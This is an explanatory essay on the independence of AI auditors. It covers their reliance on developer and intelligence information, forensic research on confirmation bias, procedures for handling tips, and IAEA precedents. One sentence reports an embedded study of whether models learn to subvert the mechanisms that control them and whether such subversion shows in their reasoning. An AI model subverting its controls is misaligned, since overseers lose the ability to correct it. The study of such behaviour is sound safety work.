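# Independence of AI Auditors from Government Intelligence and Developer Information

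## What AI auditors do and where their information comes from

AI auditors are people or bodies outside a developer's management who examine an AI system or the company behind it and report a judgement. Developers, also called labs, are the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems. Much of what an auditor needs to know about these companies is confidential, and much of what governments know about secret projects abroad is classified. Auditors therefore depend on what intelligence agencies, security bodies and the developers themselves choose to give them, and these sources usually care about the audit's result. Weapons inspectors have faced this problem for decades, but it is new for AI, and the rules are not yet settled.

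Suppose that a group of states has agreed to cap the size of training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, and has set up an inspectorate to enforce the cap. An intelligence agency in one member state tells the inspectors that a data centre in another is hiding a run far above the cap. The operator has declared the building as an ordinary cloud facility, and the agency will not say how it knows otherwise. The inspectors cannot ignore the claim, since their job is to catch hidden runs. But they cannot simply repeat it either, because the accused state would ask for evidence and they would have none. The agency might be wrong, or its government might have other reasons for wanting inspectors inside a rival's data centre.

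No such treaty is in force, but drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an arrangement in which the case could easily arise. The United States and China would each run its own verification effort, drawing on its intelligence services, to supplement that of a shared technical body.

In auditing terms, the person who receives the agency's message is an *inspector*, an auditor who acts for a state or an international body under a law or treaty. The message is a *tip*, information from outside the audit that points to a possible violation or danger. A *finding* is a conclusion the auditor can defend with evidence. Even if a tip is true, it is not a finding, because the inspector does not yet have evidence to defend it.

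### Who audits frontier AI, and how

The best-known auditors of frontier AI are non-profits, most of which call themselves evaluators. METR measures what models can do and reviews developers' risk assessments, SecureBio tests models' abilities in biology, and Transluce studies behaviour such as deception. Commercial firms have also entered the field. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Governments run their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten governmental members include Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Andrew Freedman, who heads the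 non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

Most AI auditors work at the developer's invitation. No law requires a developer to submit to outside evaluation, NPR reported, though six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The European Commission is probably the closest thing to an inspector today, since it can evaluate general-purpose models itself under the EU's AI Act. Draft rules would let it access model weights (the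 learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and hosting infrastructure, and use every level of access that a provider gives its own employees, a step that the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a combination of *evaluation* and *verification*, carried out with deep access to non-public information. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or an organisation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in a training run. In practice, evaluators usually give a model questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. Some tests measure ability, such as skill at hacking, and others check for bad conduct, such as lying. Some audits examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model.

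Recent audits involve more access to the developer's internal systems. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would have such access: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms that control them, whether tests can elicit such subversion, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI supplies auditors doing this kind of work with model checkpoints (saved states of a model in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and lets them talk to its engineers.

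The non-public evidence comes from the audited company, as it did when METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees, and METR tried to mark each place where a conclusion relied on this material.

How much that matters depends on what one thinks an audit is for. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, presents third-party assessment largely as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or safety claims, and for that purpose the developer's own records are the natural place to start. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able, eventually, to catch what a company leaves out. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

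- **Level 1:** an auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value.
- **Level 2:** the auditor gathers direct evidence over months, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.
- **Level 3:** the auditor has continuous access and uses *compute accounting*, a systematic tally of where the company's computing power went.
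- **Level 4:** the auditor adds tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware itself and inspections at short notice, enough to hold up against a determined and well-funded cheat.

Audits at the first two levels would not detect an undisclosed training run. Level 3 audits could detect a large one, and level 4 audits could detect a fairly small one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current audits reached level 1 and thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Embedded teams have since gone deeper than level 1 in some respects. Still, an auditor who relies on information the audited party provides would most likely miss the hidden run described in the agency's tip.

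### Three kinds of independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that professional codes for auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. This view is too narrow. An auditor has *financial independence* when their income and property do not depend on the result, so they own no shares in the audited company and charge no fee that varies with the verdict. They have *organisational independence* when they answer to nobody who has a stake in the audit, which is why Brundage and colleagues do not count a company's internal audit team as independent. They have *informational independence* when they can choose, check and report evidence without the supplier of the information steering the result.

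In everyday usage, "independence" usually refers only to financial and organisational ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for instance, describes it as holding no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally. Access and the freedom to publish are separate requirements, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* set out. Listing them separately is fine, but a reader who sees only the word "independent" may assume that it covers all of them.

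Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows that an auditor can be independent in money and organisation while relying on the developer for information. Transluce is an independent non-profit that takes no payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot and keeps editorial control over its report. It looks about as financially and organisationally independent as an auditor in this field can be. Yet its staff will review evaluations and transcripts that OpenAI makes available, and OpenAI decides whether they get anything more. OpenAI may also ask for non-public information to be redacted before release. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the staff will examine at least one. As safeguards, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI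 Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. The public will therefore be able to learn roughly where the evidence has gaps, but not what the missing evidence contains.

The pattern also appears outside companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African AI evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by the international network of government institutes. It separates *design authority* (who decides what to test and how) from *infrastructure authority* (who controls the computers, data, funding and model access on which the test depends). Across the twelve projects, evaluators who held only design authority never reached more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and annotated test data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United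 Kingdom led the testing; the published record shows no Kenyan team running a model. The sample is small and covers only projects with enough documentation to study, but it shows that an evaluator with no commercial tie to a developer can do serious work and still be unable to repeat the test alone.

Can one kind of independence make up for a lack of another? Adan and colleagues think not. They hold that freedom of judgement, the technical capability to run and repeat tests, and the continuity to keep going are all necessary and not interchangeable. Ghanem and Al-Bander build a similar view into a formula. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes:

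- *P*, for principal, grades who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0. An auditor whom another party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, scores 3.
- *S*, for substrate, grades how few technical components the auditor shares with the audited system. It matters chiefly when the auditor is itself an AI.
- *E*, for evidence, grades who could have altered the records without anyone noticing. The audited system's own account of itself scores 0, logs under the provider's control score 1, records that nobody can change undetected once they are lodged score 2, and records that nobody could have fabricated beforehand score 3.

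The overall grade is the lowest of the three, *g* = min(*P*, *S*, *E*). If a regulator appoints and pays human auditors who have full legal access and share nothing technical with the system, but the developer controls the logs they read, the grade is min(3, 3, 1) = 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander support the scheme with a mathematical model and a worked example, not with results from audits of frontier developers, so the numbers are best used to locate the weak point.

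Their *E* axis covers whether the audited party could have altered or invented evidence without the inspectors noticing, but the same test can be applied to an informant. An intelligence agency could alter or invent a tip undetected if the inspectors have only its word. Authentic evidence can also mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a web record that a measuring tool cut off at its size limit. Anyone can verify that the record's digital fingerprint is correct, but the fingerprint is evidence only about the part the tool read. They would have every important record include a statement of what it covers and what it excludes. A genuine satellite image of one data centre has the same limitation if the agency holds images of ten others and shares none of them. A supplier of information can therefore steer an audit by choosing what to share, even if everything it says is true.

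### Suppliers and directions

Auditors get information from three main suppliers. Intelligence agencies collect it secretly through satellites, intercepted signals and human sources. Government security bodies, which protect against attack and guard weapons secrets, have classified knowledge that an auditor may need to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. Developers have the models and the records of how they made them.

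Auditors can also pass information back to the agency or developer that supplied a tip or other evidence, which is called *return flow*. A *one-way rule* would let agencies inform inspectors but forbid inspectors from sending any findings back.

| Supplier | What it can give the auditor | What can flow back |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Tips about hidden sites, chips or training runs | Whether the tip was right; what inspectors saw on site |
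| Security bodies | Classified knowledge of weapons, hacking and other threats | Test results on what a model can do and where its safeguards fail |
| Developers | Documents, interviews, access to models and logs | Draft reports; faults to repair; signs of what the auditor knows |

Return flow can improve safety. Brundage and colleagues note that the UK and US institutes told developers about safety problems, which the developers then addressed before release. An auditor who kept such faults secret would do little good. Return flow becomes a problem when the recipient can use the information for something other than safety, or when the prospect of getting it affects what the supplier hands over.

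### Why inspectors need outside information

An inspectorate could try to avoid this problem by refusing tips, but it would then be likely to miss hidden violations. Suppose one of 1,000 data centres hides a forbidden training run, and inspectors can visit 20 centres a year. If they choose at random, they have a 2% chance of visiting that centre within the year, assuming it is on their list.

Nuclear inspectors work under the same constraint. States declare the amounts and locations of their nuclear material, and inspectors check these declarations through on-site measurement and surveillance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) offers this procedure as a model to learn from. It also explains that to find secret plants, which states do not declare, inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own, more limited information.

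*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) gives the standard argument for this arrangement. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, observes that national intelligence agencies and international inspectorates both try to judge whether states comply with arms control treaties, and that their strengths are complementary. Agencies are more flexible and better able to uncover the first evidence of clandestine activity. Inspectorates can go on site, verify what a state has declared, and confirm or disprove an allegation of cheating, because states accept them as legitimate. Inspectors can therefore test the leads that agencies find, but only if the agencies share their information.

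In *Shared Secrets*, Chesterman considers it neither feasible nor desirable for the United Nations or other international organisations to gather their own intelligence, and argues that they should instead be able to receive and use sensitive information from states. This fits Acton's reasoning, since an inspectorate that ran spies would risk losing the acceptance it relies on for access.

Arms control agreements generally permit intelligence sharing, but Acton writes that it is controversial and creates risks for both agencies and inspectorates. He still judges it critical to effective verification, and noted in 2014 that it seemed to have become more common, particularly in the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation of Iran. Inspectors cannot count on it, however, because nuclear treaties do not require agencies to share anything. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons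 for AI Treaties* describes the practice as voluntary, informal and inconsistent.

The argument carries over fairly well to an inspector under an AI treaty, who would face the same mixture of declared and undeclared sites. Brundage and colleagues expect that their highest level of audit would need government involvement, partly for access to national security information. The argument applies less well to present evaluators. Clubic reported that six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic. They see far more of the company than an ordinary outside evaluator does, but they get their information directly from it, with no second organisation in between. Anthropic holds the first evidence of anything that goes wrong there and also controls the evaluators' access.

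## How a tip can change what an auditor finds

A tip can affect the work of honest, careful inspectors even if they do not believe it. They may visit one site instead of another because of it, interpret unclear evidence in light of it, or count it twice when they combine what they know. The tip may also be false, but even a true one can distort the overall result.

### Where auditors look

In this invented example, countries A and B have each declared 20 data centres, and 4 of the 20 in each country hide a forbidden training run. Inspectors can visit 8 sites this year. An intelligence agency sends them good tips about 6 sites in country B, 4 of which hide a run. The inspectors visit all 6, plus 2 randomly chosen sites in country A.

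| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 20 | 20 |
| Sites with a hidden run | 4 | 4 |
| Visits | 2, at random | 6, from tips |
| Violations found, on average | 0.4 | 4 |
| Violations found, on average, with 4 random visits to each country instead | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each random visit in A has a 4 in 20 chance of finding a violation, so inspectors find 0.4 violations on average in two visits and have a 63% chance (16/20 × 15/19) of finding none. If they find none, they would list four violations in B and none in A, and every finding would be correct. Readers would probably conclude that B cheats and A does not, although the two countries cheat at the same rate.

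The inspectors were still right to use the tips. Eight random visits would have found 1.6 violations on average, and the tips raised that to 4.4. But it is a mistake to compare countries by the number of violations found. An agency that watches only its government's rivals can distort that comparison without intending to.

The problem gets worse if the inspectors plan next year's visits around this year's findings. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes this pattern in police searches. Officers who expect to find drugs on black teenagers stop more of them, find more drugs, and treat those finds as evidence that they were right. In the illustration, the inspectors have already caught all four violators in B. If they made all eight of next year's visits there, they would find nothing new unless someone in B had started another run, and an average of 3.6 violators in A would remain undetected.

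Inspectors can correct for this by making some random visits in both countries and reporting them separately from visits that followed a tip. Only the random visits show how common violations are, and a handful of them gives a rough estimate at best. Random visits are also less likely to find a violation. In the illustration, one in five does, compared with two in three visits that follow a tip.

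Tips also affect where people look once they arrive. Research cited in *Justice at Risk* found that crime scene investigators secured traces differently depending on whether someone had told them beforehand that the death was a suicide or a violent one. *The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) describes an experiment in which people read a mock police file with weak evidence against one suspect. Those asked early on to name the likely offender went on to look for further evidence that fitted their guess, and interpreted what they found to fit it. An inspector who has heard that the hidden run is in the east hall may likewise check every rack of chips there and walk quickly past the racks elsewhere.

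### How auditors read unclear evidence

Suppose the inspectors obtain a data centre's electricity records, which show a high, steady load for six weeks. The load could come from a training run or from a large customer using a finished model around the clock. An inspector who knows about the tip may settle on the training run without noticing that the tip influenced the decision. Psychologists use the term *contextual bias* when information that should have no bearing on a judgement changes it. Much of the experimental evidence comes from forensic science.

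A mistaken fingerprint match by the FBI prompted much of that research. In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. As Kassin and colleagues recount, the FBI matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, an American Muslim from Oregon who had been on an FBI watch list. Several FBI examiners agreed on the match, as did an examiner working for Mayfield's defence. Spanish authorities then matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The official reviews listed confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one already believes, as a contributing factor.

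*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes an experiment based on this error. The researchers recruited five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested without notice at some point in the next 12 months. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real investigation about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each expert the old pair, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for a judgement based on the prints alone. Three of the five declared a definite non-match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one still declared a match.

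Only five people were tested, and the researchers did not re-test anyone without the false story to see how often experts change their minds anyway. Kassin and colleagues cite later research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. If each of the five had a 10% chance of switching, four or more would switch only about once in 2,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless these prints were much harder than average. But the false story was an unusually strong hint, since anyone who believed it knew the "right" answer before looking. Weaker hints seem to have less effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an early study in which examiners changed 17% of their own past judgements, not far above 10%, after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a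 verified alibi.

DNA analysis has a reputation for being objective. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, tested this with data from a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had accused other men as part of a plea bargain, and the law required evidence to corroborate his testimony. The original analysts concluded that one of the accused men could not be excluded as a contributor to a mixed DNA sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at one accredited government laboratory, without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

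This is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. Nobody assigned analysts at random to hear the accusation, and the 17 disagreed among themselves without hearing it, so the original analysts might have reached the same verdict without it. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. It is better established that qualified people who followed the same guidelines read the same data in three different ways. When data can be read in more than one way, a tip could change the conclusion.

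Hall and Player tested a much larger group in 2008 and found no effect on the experts' decisions. According to the study notes in Coggle's *criminal psychology topic 2*, 70 fingerprint experts from London's Metropolitan Police volunteered. Hall and Player randomly assigned them to read about either an alleged forgery, after which the suspect left, or an alleged murder, in which the suspect shot the victim, and then gave everyone a poor-quality print to examine. The crimes differed in seriousness, but neither story gave experts more reason than the other to expect a match. A tip does give such a reason. A hint about the answer might well shift an expert's verdict even if a shocking story does not, so the 2006 and 2008 results do not necessarily conflict.

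*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that counted 29 studies with evidence of confirmation bias, across 14 forensic disciplines. Curley, Munro and Lages (2020), in *An inconvenient truth*, find the same review less convincing, noting that 13 of its 21 studies of practising examiners had fewer than 25 participants. They also object to treating bias as another word for error. They describe an experiment from *A Biased Opinion*, in which Stevenage and Bennett (2017) told students the result of a DNA test before the students compared fingerprints. Students who heard that the DNA matched were more accurate when the fingerprints also matched, and less accurate when the fingerprints did not.

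By the same logic, an auditor who has heard a true tip may reach the right answer more often. But the auditor does not know whether the tip is true, and wanted the electricity records to check it. If the tip affects how the auditor reads the records, the records no longer test the tip well.

### Counting the same tip twice

A tip is evidence, and auditors should give it some weight. Bayes' rule gives the right amount:

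odds after the tip = odds before the tip × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times likelier the tip is if there is a violation than if there is none.

Suppose that 5% of sites like the one being audited hide a violation, and that an agency is ten times as likely to send a tip about a site that hides one as about a site that doesn't. Before the tip, the odds of a violation are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The tip multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34%. If a second agency with its own sources sends an equally good tip, the odds rise to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%.

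But the second agency may just be repeating what the first one told it. In that case, it would have sent its message whether or not the site hides anything, so the message's likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 34%. Inspectors who treat the message as independent confirmation will overestimate the probability by 50 percentage points. This mistake is easy to make because agencies protect their sources, and two governments may rely on the same informant without saying so.

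Auditors can make the same mistake with their own work. Suppose the electricity records fit a training run and an ordinary customer equally well, so they should leave the probability at 34%. An analyst who knows about the tip reads them as evidence of a training run. If the team then counts the tip and the analyst's reading as two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, it raises the probability to 84%, even though the original tip is still the only evidence for a training run.

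Dror describes how this happens in court. A DNA examiner learns that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, and that knowledge influences the examiner's conclusion. The jurors hear the eyewitness directly and then, without realising it, hear the same evidence again through the DNA result. Asking a second examiner to verify the result does not help if the second examiner already knows the first examiner's conclusion. Dror cites an Oregon court that, in April 2024, refused to let prosecutors tell jurors that another firearms examiner had verified a conclusion, because the verifier already knew the first examiner's conclusions.

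Witnesses can lose their independence too. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* cites research in which people who had supported an innocent suspect's alibi withdrew their support after learning that the suspect had confessed. If a developer's engineers hear about a tip before auditors interview them, their answers may partly repeat the tip. Auditors would do better to interview the engineers before the tip reaches them, and to ask what they saw before mentioning what anyone suspects.

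### False tips

The 34% in the illustration also means that about two in three tips would be wrong, even though the agency is good at its job. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 sites hide a violation. The agency sends tips on half of the violators and one in twenty of the honest sites, which gives the same ratio of ten. That makes 25 true tips and 47 or 48 false ones. When violations are rare, honest mistakes are enough to produce most of the false tips an inspector will see. Some suppliers also lie, and weapons inspectors have had to deal with forged and disputed intelligence.

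A false tip wastes only one visit if inspectors can plainly see that nothing is wrong. It does more damage when the inspection is inconclusive. Kassin and colleagues cite a classic finding that people can keep believing something after the evidence for it has been discredited. An inspector who still believes the tip may take an empty hall as a sign that the operator moved the chips before the visit.

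Believing a false tip can also create evidence that seems to support it. In another experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, interrogators questioned participants who had committed a mock crime and others who had not, and the experimenters led some interrogators to presume guilt. Those interrogators asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession, which made the people they questioned sound defensive. Observers who later heard the tapes tended to judge these people guilty, even when they were innocent. Auditors who interview a developer's staff about a run that never happened could get similarly defensive answers.

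False reassurance is just as great a risk. The experts of 2006 heard a false story that led them to miss a correct match. Similarly, an agency that wanted to protect an ally could tell inspectors that it had already checked a data centre and found an ordinary cloud business. The inspectors might then visit, see the six weeks of steady load, and accept the innocent explanation.

### How far this applies to AI audits

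These experiments tested forensic examiners, mostly on one narrow task at a time, so their percentages don't estimate how often AI auditors go wrong. The general result should carry over best to work that resembles the examiners'. Dror and Hampikian note that context has the most influence when evidence is ambiguous and complex, and the least when the answer is plain. AI auditors make many ambiguous judgements, such as whether a model's written reasoning shows an intent to deceive, or whether chip purchases and power use fit the runs a company has declared.

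Other parts of an audit leave less room for interpretation. If evaluators give a model 500 multiple-choice questions on virology and fix the answer key in advance, knowing about a tip will not change how they grade the answers. It may still change how hard they work to get the model to perform well. An evaluator who expects to find a dangerous ability might try twenty ways of prompting for it, while one who expects nothing might stop after three. Evaluators can guard against this by setting the number of attempts before they start.

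Auditors also have some advantages over a fingerprint examiner. They can often rerun a test or ask for more logs, and a colleague in another organisation can repeat the work if the developer allows it. Using software to read the evidence is a less reliable safeguard. Dror lists as a common fallacy the idea that technology and AI protect people from bias. If auditors use a language model to grade thousands of transcripts and describe the tip in its instructions, they could bias every grade at once.

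### Recording a judgement before seeing the tip

Forensic scientists have developed a procedure for this problem called *linear sequential unmasking*. Examiners study the evidence from the scene and write down a judgement before they see anything about the suspect. They may then revise it only within limits, and they document each change (Curley, Munro and Dror, 2022, *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*). Dan Krane of Wright State University, who helped propose an earlier version in 2008, described the idea as controversial on his slides. An expanded version covers the order in which experts receive all the information they need. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, they start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

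An AI audit team could use the procedure if one member, the *tip holder*, received all the tips and took no part in analysing evidence. For the data centre and its electricity records, it might work like this:

1. The tip holder logs the tip, with its date, its stated source and any sign that it repeats an earlier one.
2. The tip holder requests electricity records from the named site and from several others chosen at random, and passes them all to the analysts without saying which is which.
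3. The analysts write down what each record suggests, how confident they are, and what else could explain it.
4. A second analyst, who has seen neither the tip nor the first analyst's answers, does the same.
5. The tip holder reveals the tip. The analysts may revise their judgements, but they keep the originals and give a reason for every change.
6. The team leader combines the tip with the analysts' original judgements, so that the tip counts once.

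Mixing the named site with random ones resembles the evidence line-up that Curley, Munro and Dror also recommend, in which the examiner has to pick the right sample from a set that includes decoys. The random sites also let the team check the analysts' judgment. If the analysts see signs of a training run in half of those sites, their reading of the named one means little.

People often change a judgement they have already recorded once they hear a suggestive story. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) showed 252 people involved in investigating deaths the same autopsy photographs from four fatal shootings, with a story that suggested either suicide or homicide. With the suicide stories, participants made 153 final judgements of suicide and 25 of homicide. With the homicide stories, they made 10 of suicide and 181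 of homicide. Participants who had to record a judgement on the photographs before hearing the story changed 45.4% of their decisions once they heard it, while those who got the story first changed only 16.3% after seeing the photographs.

Many participants skipped questions. Changing one's mind was also not necessarily a mistake, because a single gunshot wound often cannot show who fired, and the stories were legitimate evidence. Even so, the experiment suggests that an auditor's first judgement will often change once the tip is known. Writing that judgement down mainly helps by letting everyone see afterwards how much of the conclusion came from the evidence and how much from the tip. An inspector needs that record to defend a finding. A team could also adopt a rule that nobody may upgrade "inconclusive" to "training run" because of the tip alone, so an analyst tempted to do so would have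 to measure something else.

The tip holder can give away what they know without meaning to. Kassin and colleagues describe an old experiment in which rats learned to run mazes faster when the students training them believed the rats were bright. A tip holder who sits in on the analysis could similarly influence colleagues by asking an extra question about a particular site, so it is safer for them to communicate in writing. Giving up one analyst for this job is also a significant loss for a team of five or six.

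The procedure is hardest to follow during a visit. Inspectors who fly at short notice to an unremarkable cloud facility can guess that somebody sent a tip, unless they also regularly make random visits. Sometimes they need the details of the tip, for instance if it concerns a locked room that is not on the plans. Police forces have not solved this problem either. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a research review, considers it unclear how investigators could apply sequential unmasking when they examine a scene. It recommends that whoever briefs them use neutral language, and that they keep a systematic record of what they hear before and during the examination. Data centre inspectors and the people who brief them could do the same now, even if the inspectors never manage to work blind.

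## How inspectors check intelligence before they use it

An inspectorate that accepts tips needs a way to test them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest record of doing so. It runs *safeguards*, the records and inspections used to check whether states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. For more than thirty years it has also accepted *third-party information*, its term for tips from one government about another.

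### The legal basis

Under Article VIII of the IAEA Statute, each member "should" share whatever information it judges would be helpful. A government may therefore pass on a tip, withhold it, or share only part of what it knows. Under Article VII, staff may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the IAEA, and members promise not to try to influence them. But a tip is not an instruction, so a government that can't order inspectors to visit a site can still tell them something that makes a visit hard to avoid.

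In practice, a member that gives intelligence to the IAEA decides who may see it. The IAEA must assemble the information that members supply and make it available in an accessible form. Taken literally, this would let an accused state read the tip against it, but Article VII of the IAEA Statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information.

IAEA inspectors did not always want outside intelligence. Before 1991, they concentrated on the material and buildings that states had declared (Mayhew, 2021, *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*). Then they discovered that Iraq had hidden a programme that might have produced a bomb by autumn 1993. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, told the member states on its Board of Governors that outside information about where to look had been decisive. He thought an inspectorate that had only what Iraqi officials told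 it would have been a "paper tiger".

Blix proposed a unit of two specialists who would receive tips and advise him whether to use them. He accepted that suppliers might have ulterior motives, but thought ignoring the tips would be a bigger mistake. In *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020), Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats in Vienna writing in a personal capacity, describe the quarrel that followed. Western governments backed Blix, while the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, objected that he would legitimise spying and undermine sovereignty. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to obtain additional information and visit additional locations, and confirmed that inspectors should check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. It did not take up Blix's call for all members to share what they knew about violations. Today, Maslov and Ustinov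 write, nobody directly disputes that the IAEA may analyse tips, but there is still argument over how it does so.

### From tip to report

A government usually hands its material to a special assistant in the IAEA Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department, or gives a closed briefing at its embassy. This account comes from Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, former IAEA officials whom Jenkins quotes in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. Hibbs (2012) notes in *Intel Inside* that a government may degrade its photographs before sharing them, which makes them harder to authenticate.

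The next step is validation. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) promises "rigorous review and validation" of all information. But in a statement about Iran, the IAEA (2009) acknowledged that it has limited means of determining for itself whether such information is true. It therefore relies mainly on corroboration, comparing the tip with other sources and its own findings.

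A *State evaluation group*, a team of safeguards staff assigned to one country, makes the comparison. It uses three kinds of information: what the state declares, what inspectors measure and observe, and everything else, including satellite images, scientific papers and tips. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, third-party information is a very small part of the total by volume. Even a small amount can matter more than a large volume of routine accounts if it reveals a secret building.

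If the tip passes these checks, the IAEA questions the accused state. It shares the information itself only "to the extent possible", because the supplier can veto what the state sees. According to the 2009 statement, the IAEA had vetted and corroborated the tips described in the reports on Iran, and the suppliers had authorised it to share them with Iran.

Inspectors may then want to visit. In many states they can use an additional protocol, an agreement that gives them wider access. Elsewhere they may need a *special inspection*, which is allowed only on narrow grounds. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin* (2013) lists two: the state itself submits a special report, or the IAEA considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. A tip can therefore justify a special inspection only if it leads to a question that the state fails to answer adequately. Under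 the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, within some limits, and a member that refuses breaks the treaty.

Finally, the group writes up its evaluation. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues write in *IAEA Safeguards* that a division director then approves the findings, a departmental committee discusses them, and the Director General reports to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must tell all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Since governments sit on the Board, one that supplied a tip can later vote on the result.

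### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until 1992. When inspectors checked its first declaration, they found signs that it had reprocessed more reactor fuel than it admitted. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can go into a bomb, from used fuel. American satellite images also pointed to a storage site that might hold the waste. As Mayhew recounts, the IAEA reported that it could not confirm that the declaration was correct and complete, and asked for more information and access to more sites. In 1993 its Board reported North Korea for non-compliance.

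The procedure worked about as well here as it can. The inspectors had their own reason for suspicion, based on physical evidence that no intelligence agency had supplied, and the images showed them where to look. Because the two lines of evidence were independent, each made the other more credible. The wording was also careful, since inspectors could defend "We cannot confirm this declaration" from their own work but would have needed to get inside to support "North Korea has hidden plutonium at this site."

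Maslov and Ustinov write that the Board based almost all of its non-compliance decisions on third-party information. That is too strong for North Korea, where inspectors found the discrepancy through their own checks.

### The Niger documents

In 2002, governments were claiming that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. The main evidence was about a dozen pages of letters and other papers concerning a purchase from Niger. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the US government laboratory PNNL, an IAEA inspector who examined the papers says the agency took a few months to obtain them. He says it was obvious within a couple of hours of reading that they were wrong.

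He credits the inspectors' ability to check intelligence to what he calls the "coherent picture". They had worked in Iraq for years and knew the state of its nuclear programme up to 1998, so they could quickly tell whether a defector's story was new or repeated something fifteen years old. If it was new and contradicted everything they knew, they investigated further. UN inspectors in Iraq also had the unusual power to go anywhere at any time, so the only harm from a bad tip was a wasted trip, and they made several of those.

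He was most troubled that the documents had passed through many hands in national governments before anyone at the IAEA saw them. He explains that analysts shaped their work to please their superiors when people expected proof that Iraq had resumed its programme. Inspectors did not have this incentive because they worked outside that chain of command.

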